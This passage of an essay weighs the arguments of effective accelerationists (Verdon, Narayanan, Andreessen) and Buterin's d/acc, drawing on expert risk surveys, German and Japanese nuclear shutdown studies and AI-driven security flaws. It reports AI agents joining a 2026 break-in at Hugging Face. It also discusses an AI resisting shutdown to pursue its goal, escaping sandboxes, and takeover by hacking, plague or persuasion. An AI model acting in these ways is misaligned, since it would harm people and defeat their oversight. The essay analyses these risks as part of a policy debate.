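This works only if no AI gets too far ahead of the others, and if the rest notice a takeover attempt in time and prefer resisting it to joining it. None of these conditions is certain to hold. An AI that found a way to improve itself quickly might gain a decisive lead within weeks. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, also suggests that AIs will sometimes cooperate when people expect them to work separately.

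A balance of power among AIs would also protect the AIs rather than the people. In the late nineteenth century, several European powers competed for territory in Africa. None of them took the whole continent, but Africans still lost their freedom, and the rivalry sped up the conquest. People could be in a similar position if AIs became much more capable than them.

An accelerationist might answer that competing AIs would need stable rules about property and contracts, and that these rules would cover humans too. An AI that robbed people would give other AIs reason to expect the same treatment. This gives humans some protection as long as treating them differently would harm the AIs' own interests. But European governments often kept their agreements with one another about Africa while breaking their treaties with African rulers.

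Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and argued against Mark, thinks competition could kill everyone even if each AI did what its owner wanted. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Shapira (2026) says "the equilibrium is lethal". This could happen through the price of land and energy, for example. If an acre earns more from housing computers than a family can pay for the food it would grow, the owner has a reason to rent it out for computers, and the family could starve even though nobody wants that. An owner who gave up the extra income would build wealth more slowly than the others.

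Verdon's own premises make this worry more serious. He holds that the universe favours whatever captures the most energy and uses it to grow. An AI that spent some of its energy looking after humans would be at a disadvantage against one that did not. Competition might stop any single AI from taking over, but by his account it would also eliminate the AIs that looked after humans. He could avoid this conclusion by arguing that humans will stay useful enough to be worth the energy spent on them, but the thermodynamic argument doesn't show that they will.

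### Narayanan's "multiplayer game"

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who posts about AI as @8teAPi, gave an unusually confident version of the argument from competition in a debate with Shapira. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, and says it may already be smarter than any individual human. Yet according to Shapira's summary he puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". (When Shapira first asked him in the debate, he said 0%, or perhaps 5% at the high end.)

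Narayanan calls AI a multiplayer game. Improving AI requires data centres, which take money and time to build. He argues that a market with many participants would keep any one AI from dominating the future. He compares the AI in the doom scenario to a perpetual motion machine, which would run forever without fuel.

The physical world slows AI down, and people who expect a takeover within days or weeks have to explain how the AI would get enough hardware. But AI's need for money protects people only if they control the money and would refuse to spend it. Investors have been eager to pay for more powerful AI, and AIs that earned their own money might not need investors.

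Shapira suggested that an AI might design tiny self-copying machines, which might look like a giant colony of bacteria. Narayanan again called this perpetual motion, and remarked that Shapira had moved from nanomachines to bacteria. But bacteria are a fair example, because they need energy and raw materials, so they break no law of physics, and they multiply without anyone paying for them. It is uncertain whether an AI could design something similar that people could not stop, which is a reason to give that outcome a low probability but not zero.

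A probability of zero is a much stronger claim than a very low one, because no evidence can change it. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Someone who began at one in a million and saw evidence a thousand times more likely if doom was coming than if it wasn't would move to about one in a thousand. Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face break-in might make Narayanan think again. Narayanan said he already expected much crazier things, and still ruled out the death of all humans.

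He also argued that at least four billion people do not believe in doom by 2050 and that all economists agree with him. But most people have never tried to estimate the chance, and they can expect something not to happen without thinking it impossible. In an earlier debate with Shapira, the economist Noah Smith put the chance at 0.1%, which is still an expected loss of eight million lives in a population of eight billion.

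Narayanan said that all biological creatures might die, but he also ruled out the death of all humans. Both can be true only if people can survive without biological bodies, and he gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for silicon. He may therefore not count as doom some outcomes that other people would call extinction.

### Machine successors

Verdon goes further and questions whether the survivors need to be human. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter to the movement whether minds run on living cells or on something else. He describes himself as a post-humanist. He thinks it is too narrow to treat the transhumanist goal of improving human beings with technology as the only moral path, and he expects people to look back on that view as they now look back on the belief that the sun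 goes round the Earth. He argues that consciousness will have to move to non-biological materials to reach the stars, and that people should work on making that happen.

If Verdon is right, a future in which machines replace humanity is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. On an impersonal view, it could even be better than human survival if the machines were more numerous and had better lives. Bostrom's broad definition of humanity allows for a similar conclusion. Killing the people now alive would still be a terrible harm to them, and on a person-affecting view the happiness of their successors could not make up for it. Verdon's argument is much easier to accept if people become machines by choice or live alongside them.

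He also argues from evolution that human intelligence would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had feared its own offshoots. But people can be glad that they exist without thinking that earlier species would have been wrong to resist replacement. A Neanderthal who foresaw the arrival of *Homo sapiens* would have had good reason to worry. Earlier species also had no say in what replaced them, whereas people are designing AI and can decide whether to wait until they understand it better.

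The whole case depends on the machines being conscious. If they were not, the result would be one of Bostrom's flawed realizations, a rich civilization with nobody to enjoy it. Beff dismisses this possibility in one sentence, writing that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage compared with conscious ones. Earlier in the notes, he supposes that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, as water turns to ice below a certain temperature.

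Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experiences. Such a being could not be at a disadvantage, because competition rewards what a thing does. Verdon must therefore mean that consciousness makes new kinds of behaviour possible, so that machines without it would be less capable. One argument for this is that evolution gave humans consciousness, presumably because it was useful. But evolution had to work with nerve cells and small changes. Engineers do not, so they might achieve the same abilities without consciousness, just as aeroplanes fly faster than birds without flapping their wings.

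Software beats every human at chess, and few people think it is conscious, but that does not settle whether a general intelligence would need consciousness. If Verdon is right that consciousness comes with enough intelligence, the successors he envisions would have experiences, but his argument does not show that those experiences would be good. Misery might help a machine compete as well as happiness would. If he is wrong, rushing to build them could mean losing everything he wants to preserve. He offers no experiment or measurement that would distinguish the two cases, and one would be worth having before machines replace humans.

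Critics often think Verdon favours human extinction. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the aim of e/acc, for anyone who takes advanced AI seriously, as speeding up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that misaligned AI would kill everyone, wrote in 2023 that he and Verdon seemed to agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether it would be terrible. Verdon's defenders reply that he thinks a universe with less consciousness would be worse and expects markets to prevent that outcome. The notes support the first point, since Verdon wants more consciousness and dismisses zombies because he thinks they would lose. But they contain no promise that humans will be among the conscious beings who remain.

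Most people who have used the e/acc label seem to want something more ordinary than letting machines replace humanity, which perhaps 15% endorsed in 2023 surveys. Narayanan had the label on his profile for about six months because he wanted AI to arrive faster and thought that was all it meant. He dropped it after reading Land, and told Shapira that he found the emphasis on post-humanism "a little bit icky" and was also put off by the fascism he saw attached to the movement. The investor Marc Andreessen has put e/acc on his profile and called Land his favourite philosopher, but he mostly argues that technology makes human lives better.

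Some supporters of effective accelerationism want AI quickly because they expect it to cure diseases and make people richer, and they think the chance of disaster is very small. Their view doesn't depend on England's physics or on Verdon's idea that machines could succeed humans. Good evidence that AI was likely to kill everyone would give them a stronger reason to slow down than it would give someone who was content for conscious machines to take over.

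## Andreessen's manifesto and the deaths blamed on delay

In two essays in 2023, Marc Andreessen argued for developing AI quickly because of what it would do for people. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June on the website of his investment firm, a16z, he dismissed the idea that an AI might want to kill people as a misunderstanding of what software is. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October, added that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder".

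The charge of murder relies on the earlier claim that AI can't turn on people. If that claim is true, a slower pace has no large benefit to set against the deaths it causes. The manifesto accordingly contains no argument about extinction. Andreessen lists "existential risk" first among the names for a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, ahead of "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". He also names stagnation as an enemy, although Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as an existential risk.

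### Whether software can want anything

In the June essay, Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Animals fight to survive because they evolved to do so over billions of years. Software did not evolve this way, so he thinks an AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He calls the fear of killer AI "a profound category error", meaning that it treats a machine as the kind of thing that has wants.

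This doesn't settle the matter, because something can pursue goals without being alive. A chess program will trap its opponent's queen, and all that matters to the opponent is that the program picks moves that lead to a win. Developers now train AI agents to pick actions in the same way across long tasks in the real world. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face weren't alive either.

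Andreessen is right that intelligence alone need not bring a will to survive, and that films about murderous robots are a poor guide to AI. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous has to explain where the dangerous goals would come from. The usual explanation is that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers need experiments to learn how strongly real systems will behave this way, because they can't work it out from a definition of software.

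His argument also covers only disasters that an AI causes on its own initiative. He agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, and gives bioweapons as an example. He would rely on existing criminal law and on using AI for defence. Criminal law is a weak protection against bioweapons, since punishment can't undo an epidemic and is unlikely to deter terrorists who expect to die.

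Andreessen also complains that the believers in killer AI offer no testable hypothesis. This is partly fair, because nobody will be able to check a prediction of extinction after it comes true. But forecasters can make testable predictions about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on a 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If no such event happens, that will be some evidence for Andreessen. He offers no test for his own forecast that a world full of AI will without question be much safer than today's.

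### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Many of the people who build AI fear it, which suggests that the fear is not simply a misunderstanding of software. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, covers a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each researcher who reached the subject answered one of three similar questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked only about disasters that result from people's inability to control AI, and a third set a limit of 100 years. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

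Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. They answered for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

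The institute had earlier looked at why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it, as it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

| Source | Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
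| Forecasting Research Institute | 11 sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 11 concerned people, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Some individuals give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event to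 nearly the same question as Grace's.

Grace's survey may have a milder form of the same problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited, of whom about one in seven answered. If worried people were more likely to answer, the estimates are too high.

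Being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Track records don't show whether to trust subject experts or superforecasters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Accuracy about the next three years may also be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100.

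We therefore can't tell from these numbers how likely a catastrophe is, but they do show that many people who understand what software is think one is possible. Andreessen explains this belief by saying that AI risk has become a cult, and that some of the people warning about it make their living from doing so. Opinions do spread among colleagues, and money can influence them, though his firm also profits from AI. But his explanation doesn't fit the sceptics well. The institute picked them for their doubts, nine of the 11 were superforecasters, and as a group they still put the chance of a catastrophe above zero.

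The 2026 panel is a more direct problem for accelerationists, because its optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress increases the danger by leaving less time to adapt. An accelerationist can answer that the panel compared two kinds of world and did not assess any policy. Progress that is slow because AI turns out to be hard to build is different from progress that governments hold back while their rivals continue.

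### Deaths after nuclear shutdowns

As an example of deadly caution, Andreessen says the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold a technology back until they have shown it to be safe, prevented the widespread use of nuclear power. He calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime", and regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 reactors that President Nixon called for in 1973.

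Economists have studied what happened when two countries closed existing reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once, and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used machine learning and hourly power plant data from 2010 to 2017 to estimate how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost to Germany at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner reported the death toll under the headline *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

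The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), gives a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The lower figure need not mean fewer deaths, since it also depends on the monetary value economists assign to each life. According to *Out of phase*, a summary from emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Germany was still replacing nuclear power with coal and imports through 2019, even after allowing for any wind and solar power that the phase-out encouraged it to build sooner.

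All of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and imported fossil fuels raised the price of electricity by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

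In an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell and colleagues estimated that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. They dropped that comparison from the abstract of the published paper. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* explains that no deaths had been recorded as a direct result of the accident and the comparison is with deaths from the evacuation. The evacuation was also a precaution, so both figures count deaths caused by efforts to protect people from radiation.

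This is good evidence for part of what Andreessen says, that caution can kill people and that these deaths are hard to notice. No doctor can tell which German patients would have lived if the air had been slightly cleaner, and in a 2015 survey 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. But the studies measure the effect of closing working reactors, not of developing a new technology more slowly. An accelerationist may suspect that failing to build reactors caused many more deaths than closing them, since coal plants ran in their place for decades. That is plausible, but neither study estimates those deaths.

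### How far the example carries over to AI

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha could compare the costs and benefits of closing Germany's reactors because reactors had been running for decades and a few had failed. Even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste storage came to far less than $12 billion a year. Nobody has comparable records for AI more capable than people. Human extinction would also be irreversible, while almost everyone survives even the worst nuclear accidents and can learn from them. A country that regrets closing its reactors can build new ones.

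An accelerationist can answer that death is irreversible for the patients who die waiting, and that temporary restrictions often last. The economist Noah Smith adds, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, including video games and universal literacy, and that a society that gave in to every such fear would never invent anything. This is a good reply to someone who wants to stop AI because they can't rule out disaster, but it is weaker against someone with a particular reason to think AI is more dangerous than those technologies.

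The nuclear example also gives accelerationists a reason to be careful. Public fear of nuclear power grew sharply after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Within months of Fukushima, Germany reversed its plan to keep its newer reactors running. A serious AI accident could provoke a similar reaction against AI. Andreessen would presumably blame the overreaction, but patients would still go without the cures that AI could have provided.

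Closing a reactor also differs from slowing the most advanced AI because it takes away electricity that people are using. Existing AI models would keep running during a slowdown, and hospitals and drug companies could go on finding uses for them. Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent include those from car crashes, and preventing those depends more on good driving software than on superintelligence.

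Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make much difference in the near term, because they thought poverty and weak health systems were keeping deaths high. Decades-old drugs can already cure most cases of tuberculosis.

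Accelerationists answer that AI might also reduce the poverty, as several panellists suggested. The panel also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Andreessen's claim that any deceleration will cause deaths is too broad, since a short delay to the largest models might not hold up any treatments, but a long slowdown would probably cause a great many.

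### Whether delay is murder

Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. A person who buys a new car instead of donating mosquito nets may be letting children die of malaria, but few would call the purchase murder. If it were, nearly everyone with money to spare, including technology investors, would be guilty.

A better comparison for Andreessen's defenders is between a government that bans a technology and someone who holds back a lifeguard while a man drowns, since both stop other people from attempting a rescue. Holding back the lifeguard is much worse than merely staying on the beach. This seems right, but it applies only to those who restrict others, not to a company that decides to slow its own work.

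Whether a rescue is justified also depends on the danger to other people. A bystander would be right to stop the lifeguard from driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers to reach the drowning man. Drug regulators face a less dramatic version of this choice when they make patients wait while companies test new medicines. Some of those patients die, but untested medicines kill people too, so people can think a regulator is too slow without thinking it a murderer.

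If killing is worse than failing to save, that is a reason not to rush, because developers whose AI killed people would have done the worse thing, and to people who had never agreed to the risk. An accelerationist can reply that dying patients never agreed to wait. But someone who sees no moral difference between the two kinds of death has to compare the number of deaths on each side, regardless of whether one side's are called murder.

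### Setting preventable deaths against everyone's death

By the panel's figures, rapid progress would prevent about 1.1 million more deaths from the three diseases in 2050 than slow progress would. If a one-year delay pushed all of AI's benefits back by a year, each year would have the benefits of the year before, and by 2050 the extra deaths would add up to about 1.1 million, or 0.014% of a world population of eight billion. On this rough comparison, which counts every death equally, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.014 percentage points.

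Accelerationists usually hope for much more than progress against three diseases. About 60 million people die each year of all causes. If advanced AI could prevent every one of those deaths, a year's delay would need to lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. (Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a more careful count, which includes how long the survivors would live.)

Which threshold a delay meets depends on how dangerous AI is and how much safer a year's delay would make it. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay removes a tenth of the risk and that the survey estimates refer to everyone's death.

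| Estimate of the total risk | Reduction from a year's delay | Enough to offset 1.1 million deaths? | Enough to offset 60 million deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 0.012 points | No, narrowly | No |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 0.5 points | Yes | No |
| 20% (concerned group) | 2 points | Yes | Yes |

Andreessen's case for speed therefore does not require the danger to be zero. Someone can consistently favour speed if they accept the sceptics' estimate, or if they accept the researchers' 5% but expect AI to nearly eliminate death. The number of tuberculosis deaths that faster AI would prevent is itself a forecast, from the same panel that expects rapid progress to raise the risk of catastrophe. This weakens another objection Andreessen might make, that deaths from tuberculosis are certain while extinction by AI is speculation.

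The calculation leaves out everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born. Andreessen can't exclude all future people, because many of those he expects AI to save haven't been born yet. Malaria mostly kills children under five, and no child who is under five in 2050 is alive today. He could say that a child who dies of malaria is harmed, while someone who never comes to exist is not. Many philosophers find that distinction reasonable. He could then count the children AI would save without counting all the generations that extinction would rule out, and the thresholds would stay roughly the same.

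## Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technology

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Andreessen's manifesto in a November 2023 essay by asking which technologies people should speed up. Andreessen treats technology as something people can only speed up or hold back. Buterin accepts most of the case for progress. He points out that the two world wars were brief dips in an enormous rise in life expectancy over the past century, and he thinks American drug regulators are far too willing to delay treatments. But he considers AI a new type of mind that may overtake our own, and he fears that a hostile superintelligence could leave no survivors, even on Mars. He has put the probability of a catastrophe at about 10%.

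He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc*, a follow-up to the essay, Buterin (2025) describes the aim as building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without giving central authorities more power. He thinks these two goals support each other, because people who can easily defend themselves, as in mountainous Switzerland, can govern themselves without a powerful protector. When attack is easy, people tend to fight until the strongest party rules everyone.

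### Changing the order of inventions

The "differential" part of Buterin's proposal goes back at least to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, in which he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could still affect which technologies came first. The order matters because a vaccine can prevent an epidemic if it arrives a year before an engineered virus, but may be too late for millions of people if it arrives a year after.

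In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a principle for governments and research funders. Besides defensive technologies, they would advance safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful, and substitutes, which replace it, as solar power can replace coal. The principle works only if someone can predict which technologies will matter and influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible.

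Buterin's first essay was mostly about speeding up protective technologies, whereas Bostrom and Sandbrink's group also wanted to delay dangerous ones. Critics concerned with AI safety replied to Buterin that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there won't be time to build the defences. He called this the most compelling argument against his essay, and his follow-up is largely an answer to it.

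### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence in the physical world into large-scale protection and protection against disease. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not the explosions, so he values infrastructure that keeps working when distant suppliers fail. One example is satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. It would not stop a war, but it could help survivors organize food and medicine, making a permanent collapse less likely.

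One of Buterin's main examples of defense against disease is cleaner indoor air. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and filters and ventilation halve this to 1.5. If simple precautions then cut transmission by another 40%, the figure falls to 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. Starting from 1,000 new cases, ten more rounds of infection would reduce new cases per round to about 350, whereas with filters and ventilation alone they would rise to about 58,000. Filters work on viruses that nobody has identified yet, which makes them useful against engineered ones, but they would do nothing about poison in the water supply.

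In the digital world, Buterin separates attacks where reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is from those where they don't. Theft by hacking is usually the first kind, and he calls protection against it cyber defence. Web browsers, for example, run each site's program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can't freely read the user's files. An AI that took control of one program would still have to break out of the sandbox to take over the computer.

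He calls the other kind information defence. His favourite example is Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to misleading posts on the social network X. It favours notes with approval from across the political spectrum over notes that are merely popular. A crowd of accounts with the same opinions therefore has less influence, which would make it harder for an AI to turn groups against each other.

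Buterin links three of these defences to ways an AI might take over. It could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. The list is sensible, but an AI might not need to attack anyone. If companies and governments gave AIs control of factories, budgets and armies because the AIs ran them better than people did, filters and sandboxes would not prevent the takeover.

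In his 2023 essay, Buterin accepts that defence alone won't be enough. He writes that no group of people using tools by hand could match a superintelligence, and he hopes that people will gradually merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by uploading their minds to computers. But he also argues that in a competitive world, civilizations that insist on human control would lose to those that let machines lead. Merged minds would face the same pressure if their human part was slower than the machine part.

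### Central control and the limit on computing power

Buterin fears tyranny about as much as he fears extinction. Past dictators had to rely on officials and soldiers, who could refuse orders or fail to notice a rebel in a distant province. AI could watch everyone and robots could replace the soldiers. He observes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees and worries that a political elite of 500 people could use similar tools to control a country.

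In 2023 Buterin ran nine polls across three platforms about who, if anyone, should have advanced AI first. In every poll, a majority preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a ten-year head start for a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small and the respondents were presumably his followers, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks, but they suggest that some people who like technology fear a monopoly more than a delay.

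Buterin's first step to slow dangerous AI would be to make people legally liable for the harm it does. The owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks would be liable too, which would give laboratories and data centres a reason to secure their machines. Liability rules can be written without predicting much about how the technology will develop. However, a company can't lose more than it owns, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster, and acknowledges that it is largely impossible to hold them liable through lawsuits.

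If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support, under several conditions, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. The world would build it in advance and use it only at a critical moment, for instance if AI close to superintelligence began to do things that risked catastrophe.

- It would apply to industrial AI hardware and leave consumer devices alone.
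- A chip in each machine would let it keep running only if three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one of them would have no military ties.
- The signatures would cover every machine or none, so nobody could exempt an army or a favoured company.

The design makes a secret exception difficult, but each of the three bodies could stop the world's AI industry by refusing to sign. This gives them a lot of central power, which the proposal was meant to avoid. A government might also build its own chips without the lock, though that would take time and inspectors might notice.

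The limit would delay AI progress by less as algorithms improved. If better algorithms let the same chips do ten times as much every 18 months, they would offset a 90% cut in computing power after 18 months and a 99% cut after three years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during the cut, because researchers need computing power to test new ones. Buterin agrees that the measure is a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

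### Telling attack from defence

Some technologies, such as air filters, are easy to classify as defensive, but others can serve attack or defense depending on who uses them. Ukrainian forces have used satellite internet both to communicate and to control attack drones. Scientists have made viruses more dangerous to learn how to protect people from them, and Buterin thinks such research may have caused the Covid pandemic.

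Even a purely protective device can encourage an attack. A country with a perfect missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. Buterin replies that freedom is also hard to define in some cases, but people still find it a useful principle. That is reasonable for someone deciding which projects to fund, since a few mistakes would waste only some of the money. A regulator deciding what to forbid needs clearer categories, and general-purpose AI fits none of them well, because a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a virus.

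### Who would choose

Buterin doesn't want a central office to pick the technologies. He helped develop quadratic funding, in which a pool of money tops up small donations according to how many people give. A project's total, before it is scaled to fit the pool, is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each therefore produce $10,000, while one person giving $100 produces $100.

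Donations show which projects many people want, but they give people no way to object to a harmful one. Buterin proposed letting donors to Gitcoin Grants, a fund for projects related to Ethereum, pay to reduce a project's funding, but many participants hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to deal with harms than to reward benefits. His experience suggests that a broad movement could pay for better vaccines, but that holding back dangerous AI would still require governments.

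Popular support is also a poor measure of how much a project reduces risk. Buterin cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and AI models extend their answers to other projects. This could work well for software that people already use, but it is less promising for defences against a pandemic that has not happened yet, because jurors can't see which ones worked.

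### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The main precedents in Buterin's 2023 essay are pollution problems, such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer. People had years to notice each problem and repair the damage. Superintelligence might allow much less time, so it matters whether defenders can keep up with attackers when AI speeds up both. The first large test of this came in software security in 2026.

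Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws doubled along with the total, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

Repairs do not always keep pace with the discovery of software flaws. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a VulnCheck review of the company's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws (about 4% of the total) as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the 4,866 may have been reported recently, and maintainers may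 have fixed others without updating the ledger, but a model can report flaws much faster than a few volunteers can check them.

Large companies have done better. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. But *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter about AI, mentions rushed patching as one of the explanations for a series of computer outages that November.

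Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. Someone has to write the repair, test it and distribute it, and then every user has to install it. An attacker needs only one machine whose owner hasn't installed it, and can study the repair to find out what was wrong. Defenders have an advantage in the long run, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and AI can help remove them, but the danger is greatest in the years before then. AI can also help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified.

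Much of Buterin's programme depends on cryptography, which may also need replacing. In December 2026 the American government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after advances that Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls "kind of a big deal". Defenders can respond with better encryption that already exists, but they have to upgrade an enormous number of systems.

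Biological defence could be slower still. AI can help design a vaccine in days, but it can't make a factory produce billions of doses overnight or install filters in every school. These delays are a strong reason to start early, whether or not anyone slows AI development.

### Whether decentralization spreads the danger

Buterin favours open-source software, which anyone can inspect, copy and change. If a company releases a powerful AI model this way, people can check it for hidden faults and no government can monopolize it. But terrorists can also copy it and remove its safeguards. In 2002 Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers could build the weapons, because it is extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading once many people have it.

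Buterin distinguishes his view from "decentralized acceleration", which spreads AI widely without putting defence first. He thinks this approach might prevent a dictatorship but would leave a constant danger of catastrophe if attack were easier than defence. Open models also help people who want to attack the models themselves. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a February 2026 post in which he noted this weakness and suggested running models on people's own computers, with cryptographic proofs to check what the models do.

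Buterin also argues that danger often starts with central institutions, citing governments that funded risky virus research. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny of powerful laboratories, but it doesn't show that more people should have the most dangerous tools. Open designs for vaccines and air sensors would give most of the benefits without spreading those tools.

Buterin also disagrees with the many e/acc supporters who expect competition alone to keep power divided. For years Ethereum's developers have tried to stop any one program from running most of the network. The share of the largest, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it.

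### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated these questions in March 2026 on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether slowing AI is realistic. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand account on a cryptocurrency site, Verdon argued that broad competition spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it, and that decentralized checks may be too slow to matter. The objection about speed is serious, but it applies to any check on AI that depends on people reaching agreement.

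Coinlive reports that Buterin thought artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable, and he wondered whether humanity could choose the slower path.

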